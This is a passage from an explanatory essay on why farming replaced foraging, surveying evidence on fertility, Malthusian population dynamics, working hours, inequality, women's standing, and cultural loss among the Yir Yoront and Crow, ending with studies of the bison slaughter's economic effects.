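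*The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis for the Adoption of Farming* similarly proposes that farming eased the tension between people's wish to control their own food and the group's need to cooperate. But in its account, population growth came first, pushing people into larger groups with more to quarrel about. The burial evidence doesn't support this for the earliest farmers. Bowles and Choi report that the population of the Levant was stable or falling for nearly eight centuries before farming, and that some of the first farming villages stood where wild food was plentiful.

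The explanations based on storage and property are compatible. Both require foragers who had settled and kept stores, and archaeologists have found evidence of such people, including the Natufians of the Middle East. But these explanations mainly cover how farming began in a few places, not why it replaced foraging almost everywhere else.

### More births and more deaths

People seem to have had more children after they settled and began farming. The main evidence comes from cemeteries. A population with more births also buries more children, so a sudden rise in the share of young skeletons can mean women were having more babies. Bocquet-Appel (2011), in *The agricultural demographic transition during and after the agriculture inventions*, found an abrupt rise in fertility using data from 200 cemeteries and ethnography. In an earlier study, reported in Mongabay's *New evidence shows abrupt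 worldwide increase in birth rate during Neolithic period* (2006), he described "an abrupt 20 to 30 percent increase, over 500 to 700 years" in the share of immature skeletons.

It is hard to say how many extra births this represents. *When the world's population took off* puts it at about two per woman. For the Levant, *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports an estimated rise from 4.5 births per woman to 10. The second figure is probably too high, since it is well above the rate in the settled camps of the Agta, foragers in the Philippines who have very large families. The cemeteries are better evidence that births rose than of how much. The usual explanation for the rise is that women who often move camp must carry their small children, whereas settled women can have the next child sooner.

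The Agta also show how fertility could rise while health got worse. Some move between temporary camps and live mainly by fishing and foraging, while others have settled and grow crops. Page, Viguier and colleagues tested the blood of 345 Agta for *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion* (2016). Settled people were more likely to be infected with viruses and parasitic worms, and more of their children died. Yet mothers who had settled or grew crops had more surviving children, because they gave birth more often.

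*Demography of grandmothering* (Page, Dyble and colleagues, 2025) gives a total fertility of 7.7 births for settled Agta mothers and 6.6 for mobile ones. Among the Agta as a whole, 19 per cent of children die before their first birthday. The extra 1.1 births can offset only a limited rise in child deaths. For example, if 70 of every 100 children of mobile mothers survived, settled mothers would have more surviving children only if more than 60 of every 100 of theirs survived.

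The Agta are an imperfect guide to prehistory, since they trade, work for wages and live among farmers. Abigail Page, who led the Agta studies, warned in a University of Cambridge announcement against extrapolating from living foragers to prehistoric ones. The wider evidence is mixed. *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters* (Page, Ringen and colleagues, 2024) studied 10,250 women in 27 small-scale societies. Societies classed as farmers were no more fertile than those classed as foragers. Women who farmed more did have more children, but the effect was small, at about a third of a child for an increase of one standard deviation in the share of their work spent on farming. The effect varied between societies and was weak in several that farmed intensively.

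Even a small advantage in population growth is enough if it lasts. A population that grows by 0.1 per cent a year grows by about 2.5 per cent in a 25-year generation, which takes an average of only 2.05 surviving children per woman instead of 2. Nobody living through such growth would notice it. After 2,000 years the population would be more than seven times larger.

### The Malthusian trap

This growth also helps explain why the extra food did not make people richer. In a Malthusian trap, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, extra output leads to a larger population until income per person falls back to where it was. Income falls because land is limited, so each additional worker adds less food.

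In a simple model, total output is A × √L, where L is the number of people and A measures how much the land and the available methods can produce. Income per head is therefore A ÷ √L. Suppose a valley holds 100 people and A is 100. Total output is 1,000, or 10 units each. If farming raises A by half, to 150, output rises to 1,500, or 15 units each.

Better-fed people have more surviving children, so the population grows. When it reaches 144, income per head has fallen to 12.5 and half the gain is gone. When it reaches 225, or 2.25 times its original size, income is back to 10 (150 ÷ 15). At 0.1 per cent growth a year, this takes about 810 years, or some 32 generations. In practice it would probably take longer, since growth would slow as income fell.

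Bowles's estimates give no reason to think that income ever rose by half, as it does in the example. The example also ends with farmers as well off as their forager ancestors, whereas many seem to have been worse off. For them to end up worse off, the population must have been able to keep growing at a lower income than before. Settling could have made this possible by making children easier to raise. In Matranga's model, a steady diet has the same effect by raising fertility, so the settled population stops growing only when its average food supply has fallen below the mobile band's.

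If population growth now stops when income falls to 8 units instead of 10, the valley fills up to about 352 people, each 20 per cent poorer than the foragers were. Guzman and Weisdorf (2015) describe a similar outcome. They write that once fertility had returned to its original level, farmers were more numerous and worse nourished than their forager ancestors and worked longer hours.

The model leaves out a good deal. It treats land as fixed, though for thousands of years farmers could move to new land. It divides food equally, so it cannot show a landlord taking the extra and leaving most families with no gain even at the start. It raises A once, though some economists have argued that larger populations may also produce more inventions. One proposal that Matranga surveys is that a very large loss of population can push a society into a lasting pattern of higher death rates and lower fertility.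 Others argue that incomes can stay above subsistence if people value things other than food, such as entertainment. The model also measures only income, not illness, hours of work or variety of diet. It is best used to explain why better methods could fail to raise living standards for centuries, and it cannot predict how well any particular group of farmers lived.

### Did foragers convert, or did farmers replace them?

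Farming can spread when foragers take it up themselves, or when farmers move in, have more children and take over the land. DNA can help distinguish these two cases. If foragers had simply copied their neighbours, the first farmers in each region would share most of their ancestry with the foragers who lived there before.

Researchers at Penn State University concluded from ancient DNA in 2025 that farming spread through Europe mainly by migration, rather than by foragers adopting it. It advanced about a kilometre a year on average. Matranga finds that it spread faster in places with more seasonal climates and suggests that foragers there had more reason to adopt it. But if most of the spread was migration, the migrants' cereals may have grown better in those places.

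By contrast, Olalde and colleagues describe local communities that took up farming slowly in the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse, where forager ancestry lasted so long. Women from farming groups played a part in the change. Farming could therefore spread through contact and family ties as well as by farmers replacing foragers. In the places where farming began, such as the Levant and China, the first farmers must also have been local foragers.

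When farmers replace foragers, a region's average living standard can fall without any individual choosing a worse life. Imagine a region with 1,000 foragers whose living standard is 10 and 1,000 farmers whose living standard is 8, so the average is 9. Suppose nobody switches between farming and foraging, and each group's living standard stays the same. If the number of foragers also stays the same while the number of farmers grows by 0.1 per cent a year, there will be about 7,400 farmers after 2,000 years, and the average will have fallen to about 8.2.

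Farmers pushed many foragers off rich coasts and riverbanks. Bowles suggests that farmers invested more in weapons because their grain and animals were worth stealing, and could then use those weapons and their greater numbers against their neighbours. Whether farmers fought foragers or just outnumbered them, comparisons of skeletons barely capture the foragers' losses, because they measure how healthy the farmers were, not what happened to the people they displaced.

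A practice can spread because it helps a group grow or defeat its rivals, even if it doesn't improve the lives of the people who follow it. The spread of farming is therefore only weak evidence that farming was good for farmers. It also isn't evidence that farming was bad for them, since a practice that improves people's lives can spread in the same way.

### Why there was no easy way back

In the early stages people could and sometimes did return to foraging. *Spread of the cycles* explains that foraging gives better returns where there are few people, and that farming becomes worthwhile alongside it only once the population passes a certain density. Either a fall in population or an improvement in foraging could reverse the change. This is consistent with the historical cases of return, and with the many societies that mixed farming and foraging.

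Returning to foraging became much harder after the population had grown. In the valley that farming filled with 352 people, each person lives on 8 units of food. If they all went back to foraging, A would fall from 150 to 100, and each person would have 100 ÷ √352, or about 5.3 units, a third less than they had as farmers. For the rest to live as well as their forager ancestors, who were richer than the farmers, about 250 people would have to leave or die. The choice would be even harder in Harari's Jericho, where the population grew tenfold. By then other farmers often occupied the land that people might have moved to.

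Bowles and Choi's account suggests that private property also made it hard to return to foraging. Once most people respected private fields and stores, someone who went back to sharing would give food away and get little in return, and a family that wanted to hunt would find other people's crops and animals on the land. The whole group would have had to change together. People also had little reason to try, because the population had grown so slowly that no one remembered a time when there was enough wild food for everyone.

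## Did farming bring more work and less equality?

Farming probably lengthened the working week for most people who took it up, but nobody can say by how much. The evidence comes from recent peoples, and the often-cited estimate of a 15-hour forager week leaves out more than half of the work. Lasting differences in wealth typically appeared more than a thousand years after people began growing crops. The first farmers therefore seem to have worked longer hours without a ruling class to support. Women may have lost more than men, though this depended on the kind of farming.

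### The forager's working week

In the 1960s Richard Lee questioned anthropologists' long-held assumption that foragers' life was "a precarious and arduous struggle for existence". He had lived with the !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari Desert, and for four weeks in July and August 1964 he recorded when each adult in one camp left to find food and when they came back. They went out about two and a half days a week for about six hours each time, or about 15 hours a week. Other versions of his figure are as high as 20 hours.

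In *The Original Affluent Society* (1972), Marshall Sahlins paired this with a study from Arnhem Land in northern Australia, where adults spent four or five hours a day getting and preparing food. He argued that people can be affluent either by producing much or by wanting little, and that foragers were affluent because they wanted little. Some foragers had rejected farming. The Hadza of Tanzania, who lived among farmers, told an anthropologist that growing crops would be too much hard work, and the !Kung asked Lee why they should plant when there were so many mongongo nuts.

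Sahlins mentioned that the 15 hours excluded cooking and making tools. The anthropologist David Kaplan (2000), in *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"*, thought this omission undermined the argument. Lee later added the time that the !Kung spent on cooking, butchering, fetching water and firewood, cleaning, and making and mending tools. The total came to 44.5 hours a week for men and 40.1 for women, not counting childcare, which left them much less leisure than the 15-hour figure suggests. Lee pointed out that the !Kung week still looks short next to a modern one, because people with full-time jobs also cook, clean and shop.

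Kaplan also showed how thin the evidence was. One of the Arnhem Land groups consisted of nine adults with no children to feed. Researchers had collected them from a mission station and persuaded them to live off the land. On the fifth day, several of the men walked off to buy flour and rice. Lee's four-week study ended just before the leanest months of the year.

Some of the leisure was also unwelcome. In 1974 high winds destroyed most of the nut crop in one !Kung area and heavy rain scattered the game, so people sat in camp because they could find nothing worth hunting or gathering. The G/wi, another Kalahari people, rested from about 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. because working in the midday heat could kill them. Nancy Howell, a demographer who spent two years with the !Kung, reported that they were very thin and often complained of hunger, whatever the season. These foragers' short working week is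 therefore poor evidence that they lived comfortably.

### What happened when foragers took up farm work

Most of this debate compared foragers with people in industrial countries, which cannot show what happened when foragers began to farm. The Agta of the Philippines offer a closer test. *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time* (Dyble, Thorley and colleagues, 2019) compared ten Agta camps. Four times a day, in daylight, the researchers recorded what each person in the camp was doing, making 10,706 observations of 359 people. In some camps all the work done outside camp was foraging, while in others up to 80 per cent of it was something else, mostly labour on rice farms.

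People in the more agricultural camps worked longer. The University of Cambridge announcement of the study gives about 30 hours a week for Agta who mainly farmed and 20 for those who foraged, not counting chores and childcare. In the published estimates, for each extra percentage point of outside work that was not foraging, adults spent 0.164 points more of their daylight time working outside camp and 0.185 points less at leisure. In a week with 84 hours of daylight, that means about 11 more hours of work and 12 fewer of leisure in a camp where 80 per cent of outside work was not foraging than in one where all of it was foraging. The estimates are imprecise because there were only ten camps, and the 95 per cent range for the lost leisure runs from about 1 hour to 24.

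Women lost most of this leisure. The same calculation gives a loss of nearly 19 hours a week for women and about 6 for men, and the men's loss could easily be due to chance. Dyble and colleagues suggest that men and women can share farm tasks more easily than hunting or fishing, which take years to learn. They also suggest that men, who already did most of the work outside camp, may have had no more leisure to give up.

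The Agta differ from the first farmers in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Few of them own rice fields, so they mostly work on other people's farms. Their neighbours' irrigated rice can yield three crops a year and is probably far more productive than early farming was, which makes farm work look better than it would have been 10,000 years ago. Foraging also looks better than it would have been before farming, because the Agta can trade with farmers. They sell or swap about half of their fish and meat, and the researchers estimate that they get 2.5 to 3.5 times as many calories in rice as they give away.

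Working for others may also lengthen the working week, whatever the work is. Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019), in *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society*, used records of how 863 adults in eight small societies spent their time between 1972 and 1987, counting housework and childcare as work. Men who produced only for their own households worked about 45 to 47 hours a week, and men who worked entirely for the market worked 10 to 15 hours more. Women worked about 53 hours in either case.

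This study tests the effect of markets and provides little evidence about farming, since most of the eight societies already grew crops or kept herds. Only the Efe of the Ituri Forest in central Africa lived mainly by foraging, and they had the second-shortest working hours of the eight. However, markets alone do not easily explain the Agta result, because market work was associated with longer hours for men in these societies, whereas Agta women lost leisure.

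Recent foragers differ from ancient ones in ways that could make their lives harder or easier. Sahlins called surviving foragers "displaced persons", left with land that farmers did not want, so ancient foragers on rich coasts and rivers may have lived more easily. On the other hand, recent foragers often have metal tools and neighbours to trade with. Stieglitz notes that no single living population represents the past, although taken together such groups share more with it than rich countries do. Studies of these groups can show that foragers need not work all day and that people who take up farm work can lose leisure, but not how many hours a week people worked in 10,000 BC.

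Bowles's productivity estimates also suggest that farming took more work. If farming yielded only about three-fifths as much food per hour as foraging, a family living on cereals would have had to work more than 50 percent longer. Like the other evidence, these estimates rely mostly on recent peoples, so the two are not fully independent. Still, they agree, and early farmers more likely than not worked longer hours than foragers.

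### Measuring wealth by the size of houses

Diamond and Harari also blamed farming for creating elites. To test this, most archaeologists now measure inequality with the *Gini coefficient* of house sizes, which works even where nobody kept accounts. The coefficient is 0 if all the houses in a settlement are the same size and approaches 1 as one house takes up nearly all the space. It equals half the average difference in size between two houses picked at random (the same house can be picked twice), divided by the average house size. Four houses of 40, 60, 80 and 140 square metres have a Gini of 0.25, while houses of 20, 20, 40 and 200 square metres have a Gini of 0.5.

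House size is a reasonable stand-in for wealth because building takes labour, materials and help from other people over a long time. According to *The emergence of urban scaling in Ancient Southwest Asia*, it is a better guide to what a household could expect to produce over the years than to its income at any one moment. But some houses are large because the family is large. The measure also misses wealth in land, herds or captives, and it compares only households in the same settlement.

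*Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies* (Monique Borgerhoff Mulder, Samuel Bowles and colleagues, 2009) estimates how much of an advantage children inherited in 21 recent small societies, counting material goods, bodily strength and skill, and social ties as wealth. *Greater post-Neolithic wealth disparities in Eurasia than in North America and Mesoamerica* (Timothy Kohler, Michael Smith and colleagues, 2017) calculates Gini coefficients, a measure of inequality, from house sizes at 63 ancient sites.

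| Way of life | Extra wealth of children whose parents had 10 per cent more | Gini of wealth, recent societies | Median Gini of house sizes, ancient sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 1.9 per cent | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Small-scale growers | 1.8 per cent | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Herders | 4.3 per cent | 0.42 | not given |
| Larger-scale farmers | 3.6 per cent | 0.48 | 0.35 |

In the recent societies, people who grow crops in small plots with hand tools are about as equal as foragers. Inequality is much higher among herders and larger-scale farmers, whose main wealth is animals and land that parents can hand down, which a hunter cannot do with his skill. Among the ancient houses, inequality rises more steadily, but there too the most unequal places are those with larger-scale farming.

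*Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies* (Kohler, Bogaard and Ortman, 2025) dates the change using a much larger sample of more than 47,000 homes from over 1,100 sites, spanning more than 10,000 years. Lasting inequality typically began more than a thousand years after people in a region started to grow crops. Washington State University's announcement of the study, *New study reveals wealth inequality's deep roots in human prehistory* (2025), puts the delay at roughly 1,500 years, or 60 generations.

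In *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, Kerig, Crema and colleagues (2025) compared Ginis in nine regions during the 2,000 years before crops became common with those of the 2,000 years after, and found no clear rise in any region. Most medians lay between 0.2 and 0.3. The data for western Asia are good enough to make a large change unlikely. The Andes have too few sites to tell, and the Americas in general show weak signs of an increase. The comparison might also miss a rise towards the end of the second period. Even so, the delay before any clear rise makes it hard to attribute inequality to farming alone.

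### Why did inequality take so long?

One explanation, which the political scientist James C. Scott proposed in *Against the Grain*, is that the first states depended on cereals because cereals are easy to tax. According to Lanchester's summary in *The Case Against Civilization* (2017), grain ripens above ground and all at once, so an official can assess the field, return at harvest and take a share that keeps and travels well. Cassava and potatoes grow hidden in the soil, and someone has to dig them up one by one. Scott found no states in history that lived on cassava, yams or sweet potatoes.

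The economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali (2022) tested a similar idea in *The Origin of the State*. They argue that the rise of elites depended on whether anyone could seize the crop. They reject the traditional view that elites arose to live off the surplus from better farming, because population growth would have absorbed the extra food. Using records of traditional societies and maps of which crops suit each area, they found more levels of political authority where cereals grew much better than roots and tubers. Higher land productivity alone did not have the same effect. This is good evidence that the type of crop mattered. But farmers in western Asia grew wheat and barley for thousands of years before states appeared there, so grain made taxation possible but was not enough to cause it.

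Land shortage fits the delay better. While good land is plentiful, a poor family can clear its own plot, and a rich neighbour has little power over it. Once the land is full, whoever inherits the best fields owns something that others need. Because early farming populations grew slowly, several centuries or more could pass before land ran short. Kohler, Bogaard and Ortman found that lasting inequality went with terracing, irrigation and other signs that land had become the limit on production, and also with the growth of large settlements that dominated smaller ones. In *Wealth inequality in the prehispanic northern US Southwest*, Kohler, Bird and colleagues (2023) found the same link to land on a smaller scale. Among Pueblo farmers between the late 800s and the late 1200s AD, house sizes were more unequal when unoccupied good farmland was scarcer.

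The 2017 study offered a different explanation for inequality in Eurasia, where it found the highest levels. Eurasian families with oxen to pull ploughs could farm far more land than those without, and horses later carried a warrior elite. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* describes the pattern behind this idea, in which inequality rose in Eurasia from about 2,500 years after farming began but did not rise in the same way in the Americas. But Kerig and colleagues found no increase in inequality in the 2,000 years after draught animals became common. If anything, house sizes became slightly more alike, perhaps because each farm was about as large as a team of oxen could work. *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality* (Ortman, Bogaard and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that larger settlements and higher output did not predict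 inequality well.

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) that people had more choice than such explanations allow. Some peoples had hierarchies without farming, such as the salmon-fishing peoples of North America's north-west coast, who had nobles and slaves. Farming also did not always lead to hierarchy, and the early farming town of Çatalhöyük, in what is now Turkey, supports this point. According to *But some were more equal than others*, its households had broadly similar access to staple foods. Differences in income grew in the middle of the town's history and then shrank, possibly because the residents deliberately limited them, and there is no evidence that they became permanent.

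There was also inequality before farming that house sizes within a village cannot reveal. Dow and Reed (2023) argue in *The economics of early inequality* that it began as a difference between places. Once foragers had settled at the richest sites, they could keep outsiders away by force, and everyone else had to live somewhere worse. If this is right, then where foragers had already settled, comparing early farmers with equal foragers overstates how equal people were before farming.

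People with similar houses could also differ in standing. Kerig and colleagues describe communities in New Guinea where leaders known as "big men" gained prestige by collecting pigs and shells and giving them away. Their houses were much like anyone else's, so an archaeologist measuring floors would miss them. Wealth stayed fairly equal for a long time in many farming societies, but nobody can tell whether authority did.

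Early states brought harsher inequality. In Scott's account, irrigating Mesopotamia's grain fields took heavy labour, rulers forced people to do it, and wars brought in slaves. The earliest written tablets are mostly lists, and their most common subjects after barley are war captives and slaves. But for most of this history, states governed only some of the world's farmers. Scott estimates that much of humanity may never have met a tax collector before about AD 1600. The people who suffered most from inequality were therefore a later and smaller group than the first farmers.

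### Did farming lower women's standing?

The Agta study shows that women lost leisure time, but longer hours do not necessarily mean lower standing, since a woman who earns rice might gain influence at home. The best-known evidence about women's standing comes from the anthropologist Patricia Draper, who lived with the !Kung in the late 1960s and compared camps in the bush with villages where some of them had settled (*!Kung Women*, 1975). In the bush, women gathered much of the food, travelled far from camp to do it, and decided how to share what they brought home. In the villages, men tended cattle, learned the languages of neighbouring herders and dealt with outsiders, while women stayed closer to home and did more housework. People also divided tasks more strictly by sex.

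Draper saw the same people living in two ways, which is a great advantage over comparing unrelated societies. But the villages were next to those of Herero and Tswana herders, whose men already held most of the authority. The !Kung may have copied their neighbours, or men may have gained influence because herders and officials preferred to deal with men. Either could have happened without farming. The first farmers had no such neighbours, so Draper's findings cannot show that settling down lowered women's standing in their societies.

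Other researchers blame the plough for inequality between men and women. The economist Ester Boserup proposed in 1970 that women do much of the field work where people farm with hoes, but that men took over where people used ploughs, because ploughing takes more strength and is hard to combine with minding children. Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn (2013) tested this in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* by linking records of traditional farming to people alive today. They found that among people whose ancestors used the plough, fewer women work outside the home or take part in politics, and attitudes to women's roles are less equal.

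Societies that already favoured men might have been quicker to adopt the plough. To account for this, the economists also compared places by whether the local land suited crops that benefit more from ploughing, such as wheat and barley, or less, such as millet and roots. The pattern remained, and it also appeared among the children of immigrants to the United States and Europe, who had grown up under the same laws as their neighbours. That suggests families pass on beliefs about women's roles long after they stop farming.

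This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of countries, but it has weaknesses. Ploughs spread mainly across Europe, Asia and North Africa, along with states, world religions and rules that kept land in the male line. Land that suits wheat may have encouraged those too, so it is hard to be sure that the plough itself caused the inequality. The outcomes are also modern, so they are little guide to how women lived in ploughing villages 4,000 years ago.

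The plough also came too late to have lowered women's standing among early farmers, even if it did so later. Kerig and colleagues date the spread of draught animals in western Asia to about 3500 BC, some 5,000 years after farming began in Mesopotamia.

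## What happens to meaning and status when a way of life ends?

People who lose a way of life can also lose their standing and sense of purpose, but not always. In northern Australia, Aboriginal beliefs survived changes that an anthropologist had expected to destroy them. On the Great Plains of North America, the loss of the bison made one people's old measures of a good life useless, and the nations that had depended on the herds are still poorer than other Native American nations. Excavations cannot show what early farmers felt, so the evidence comes from recorded history, mostly from peoples under colonial rule.

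Colonial rule makes this evidence hard to interpret. A people who stopped hunting because a government took their land also lost the freedom to travel and often many relatives. If they despaired afterwards, the cause could be the new livelihood, the conquest or both. The most useful cases are those where the two causes can be partly separated, either because new tools reached people who still held their land, or because researchers can compare conquered peoples who lost their livelihood with others who kept more of theirs.

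### Steel axes on Cape York

The anthropologist Lauriston Sharp spent 29 months between 1933 and 1935 with Aboriginal groups on western Cape York Peninsula who still lived by foraging on their own land. In his 1952 article "Steel Axes for Stone Age Australians", he described what happened when missionaries gave steel axes to one of these groups, the Yir Yoront.

Only men made and owned stone axes. Women used them constantly, to cut firewood for example, but had to borrow them from a husband or male relative, and young men borrowed from older ones. Every loan was a reminder of who ranked above whom. The stone itself came from quarries far to the south, and men obtained it by giving spears to trading partners, whom they met at large ceremonial gatherings. The axe also had a place in myth, as one of the totems of a particular clan. (A totem here is an animal, object or event that myths connect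 to a clan and its land.)

Missionaries gave steel axes to women and young men too. An older man might now have to borrow from someone who used to borrow from him, and he had less reason to keep up his trading partnerships. The new owners gained independence, so part of the status the older men lost went to other people.

Sharp was more worried about belief. No myth explained the steel axe, and it was unclear which clan it belonged to. He thought the Yir Yoront connected land, clans and totems so tightly that a large change in one would upset the others. He wrote that the axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system". He expected people to abandon their totemic beliefs altogether and to suffer anxiety, apathy or more accusations of sorcery. He thought missionaries could then help them build new beliefs.

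In *Goods and Gods*, the anthropologist John Taylor describes going to find out whether this had happened. He began in 1968 at Edward River, a settlement of about 280 people that had grown up around an Anglican mission founded in 1938. Only some of the residents were Yir Yoront, and the rest of the Yir Yoront lived at another settlement 65 km to the south. But Edward River also included other groups Sharp had studied, and Taylor argues that the prediction applied equally to them.

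Taylor found that children and adults could name their main totems without hesitation, and he could match the sites they showed him to maps that Sharp had made. Men still owned the axes, and women still had to borrow them. The mission's records seemed to support Sharp's account, since about 270 people had been baptised by 1967 and 25 of the 53 recognised couples had married in church. But church attendance fell steeply around the time the state government took over the settlement that year.

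The beliefs had survived partly because people kept revising them. In one myth, two brothers set fire to a huge grass hut while everyone inside is asleep. In the version Taylor heard, those who jumped out first were unburnt and became white people, while others, burnt to different degrees, became the ancestors of other peoples. Taylor thinks someone added this part to an older story, which makes sense without it. People also identified the Christian God with Poonchr, a creator in their own mythology who lived in the sky.

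Rituals changed in a similar way. People had traditionally closed off the place where someone died for a period of mourning. This became impractical once the government built permanent houses, so people devised a "house opening" ceremony, held after a Christian burial, that allowed another family to move in. It combined dances modelled on those of Torres Strait Islanders with parts of their own old initiation dances. The last initiation ceremony was held in 1946. Its end removed a source of status, since initiation had marked a boy's passage to manhood and a man's progress to higher ritual rank.

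Taylor traced Sharp's mistake to an unusual list of more than 220 totems, including sores, shame and the intellect, that Sharp had recorded for a single clan of about 40 people. If the other 25 clans had as many, the totems would have numbered about 5,000 and covered nearly everything in the world, leaving no place for anything new. Taylor never found a list nearly as long, and the people he knew didn't think any one group had all the stories. When he asked about feral pigs, which Europeans had introduced, a man told him there must be a story place for them somewhere and that it probably belonged to a white man.

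Taylor concluded that the anxiety Sharp had seen was a "short-run perturbation" about how to secure a regular supply of European goods, and that people resolved it by inviting the Anglicans to set up a mission. He arrived more than thirty years after Sharp, so his account is a reconstruction, but the survival of the beliefs is good evidence against a general collapse.

By 1988, however, Taylor was reporting widespread alcohol abuse, rape, theft, neglect of children and old people, and fights at Edward River that quite often ended in killings. He did not try to explain these problems in the article. Residents said they lacked the "story" for alcohol and did not yet know how to use it. In his thesis, *Of Acts and Axes*, Taylor (1984) had described another difficulty. The government hoped to turn Edward River into something like an ordinary country town, but outsiders still managed it and residents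 had adapted to having them there.

People at Edward River therefore kept a rich set of beliefs while losing much of their control over daily life. Settlement, mission, wages, welfare payments and government management all came within a few decades, so nobody can say which of them caused the damage. The earlier period is closer to a test of new technology alone, because steel axes arrived while people still lived on their land and found their own food. The upset the axes caused seems to have passed within a generation or so.

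### "After this nothing happened"

The Crow, a people of the northern Great Plains, lived mainly by hunting bison and fought neighbouring peoples to protect their hunting grounds. Near the end of the nineteenth century they gave up this way of life under pressure and settled on a reservation. In the late 1920s their chief, Plenty Coups, recalled that his people had lost heart when the bison disappeared and had never recovered, and that "after this nothing happened."

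The philosopher Jonathan Lear built his book *Radical Hope* around those last four words. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Lear asks what the words would mean if they were literally true. He declines to treat them as an expression of depression, because that would replace what Plenty Coups said with a modern reader's explanation.

Lear's answer depends on what the Crow honoured. A warrior could plant a stick in the ground before the enemy to show that he would defend that spot or die. This was one way of "counting coups", and the men who counted the most coups had the highest standing, as Plenty Coups's name suggests. Lear argues that the act made sense because a people who followed the herds had no fixed borders and had to force rivals to recognise their claim to wherever they were hunting.

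War shaped everyone's standing among the Crow, including people who never fought. The anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited them in the early twentieth century, reported that both girls and boys were named after a famous man's exploits, and that women gained honour from their husbands' deeds. Prayers and visions were largely about success in war.

Once the fighting and hunting ended, no one could count coups. Lear distinguishes this from ordinary failure. A warrior who planted his stick and was driven back had failed, but he and everyone watching knew what he had attempted. On the reservation a man could still push a stick into the ground, but it would no longer be an act of courage or even a failed attempt at one. Lear compares two diners who want a buffalo burger. One can't have it because the last buffalo is dead, and the other because he lives in a future without restaurants, where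 "ordering" no longer means anything.

This is why Lear thinks the loss differs from sadness. A grieving person usually still knows what would count as a good life, even if it is out of reach. Plenty Coups's people, the Crow, had lost the standards for judging a life, including what it meant to be brave, to be a chief, or to prepare a son to be a warrior. One Crow woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." On Lear's account, someone could recover their spirits and still lack those standards.

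Plenty Coups did not give up, and Lear calls his attitude "radical hope." Plenty Coups had reported a dream that foretold the end of the Crow way of life and promised that the Crow would survive if they learned to listen and observe like the chickadee. The dream did not show what kind of life would follow. Lear calls this hope radical because it is hope for something good that the person does not yet have the concepts to understand. He argues that acting on it takes a more general kind of courage than courage in battle.

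Plenty Coups led his people into farming, allied them with the United States against rival nations, encouraged the young to attend university, and took delegations to Washington that helped the Crow keep large territories.

The Sioux chief Sitting Bull thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the American government, as the Crow chief Plenty Coups did, and the government's record of broken agreements gives Sitting Bull's view some force. Lear says both men deserve respect and does not decide between them. The reviewer thinks Lear's own account favours Plenty Coups, who cooperated warily and had a more realistic view of the situation. The reviewer is less sure that anyone can sustain such hope without faith in something definite, such as God, history or human resilience. The Crow believed they were under God's protection, so their case cannot show whether people can sustain hope without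 such faith.

Lear's argument also rests heavily on Plenty Coups's remark, made in old age, that "nothing happened." His later career makes the remark hard to accept literally, since keeping the land mattered a great deal. Lear could reply that such achievements counted by new standards that Plenty Coups had helped to create, which was the purpose of radical hope. But then "nothing happened" would describe the time between one set of standards and the next, not a permanent condition.

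The reviewer also suggests why the Crow were so vulnerable. A violinist whose profession disappeared would be hit hard, but could still find purpose as a parent, in a church or in another career. Among the Crow, family, religion and rank all depended on hunting and war, so the loss of hunting and war undermined all three. A society with more varied sources of standing should cope better.

### What losing the bison added to conquest

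Lear's account cannot separate the end of hunting from the conquest that came with it. Economists have tried to separate the two by comparing Native American nations that depended on the bison with those that never did. Both groups lived under the same conquering government, which confined them to reservations and restricted their travel. The gap between them therefore estimates the harm that losing the bison added, and leaves out the harm that conquest did to both.

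The number of bison fell from about eight million in 1870 to fewer than 500 twenty years later. In 1871 tanners in England and Germany found a way to turn the hides into commercial leather, and hide hunters flooded the plains. Army commanders encouraged the killing because they thought it would force Native people to settle on reservations. By the early 1880s many communities were starving, and some ate their horses and old clothing.

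Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2024), in *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes on the Great Plains*, report that people in bison-reliant nations had been among the tallest in the world, but that people born after the slaughter were no taller than other Native Americans. In the early 1900s a child in one of these nations was more likely to die than a child in a nation that had never relied on the bison, by 16 percentage points, and working-age men were 19 points less likely to report an occupation. Income per head has been about 25 per cent lower from the second half of the twentieth century to the present. (An earlier draft put this at 28 per cent.)

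In their 2022 draft, Feir, Gillezeau and Jones counted a nation as exposed if its territory overlapped the range where bison survived in 1870 and bison was one of its main foods. The second condition matters because some peoples, such as the Mandan, lived among the herds but mostly farmed. This gave 23 exposed nations and 106 that had never relied on bison.

For height, they used measurements of Native Americans that the anthropologist Franz Boas and his team took between about 1889 and 1903. The calculation, known as difference-in-differences, is:

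effect = (change in height in bison nations) − (change in height in other nations)

Suppose that in the bison nations, people born after the bison disappeared were 3 cm shorter for their age than earlier generations, while in the other nations they were 0.5 cm shorter. The estimated effect would be the difference, a loss of 2.5 cm. Subtracting cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general decline in living conditions.

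The actual estimate was also about 2.5 cm, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.8 to 4.1 cm. Before the slaughter, men and women in bison nations were each about 2.7 cm taller than those in other nations. Heights in the two groups had followed similar trends until then, which supports the method. However, everyone in the "after" group was born after 1886 and was at most about 17 when Boas's team finished. The comparison therefore shows that children were short for their age, and some may have caught up later. But if the weakest children died before anyone measured them, the true loss was larger.

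The figures for child mortality and occupation are less certain. They come from the 1900 census, so there is no earlier measurement to compare them with, and they depend on adjustments for differences between the nations. In the 2022 draft, women in bison nations reported that 76 per cent of their children had survived, compared with 83 per cent elsewhere. This 7-point gap grew to 10 after adjustment, and to about 16 among mothers born after the slaughter began. All three comparisons show lower survival in bison nations, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

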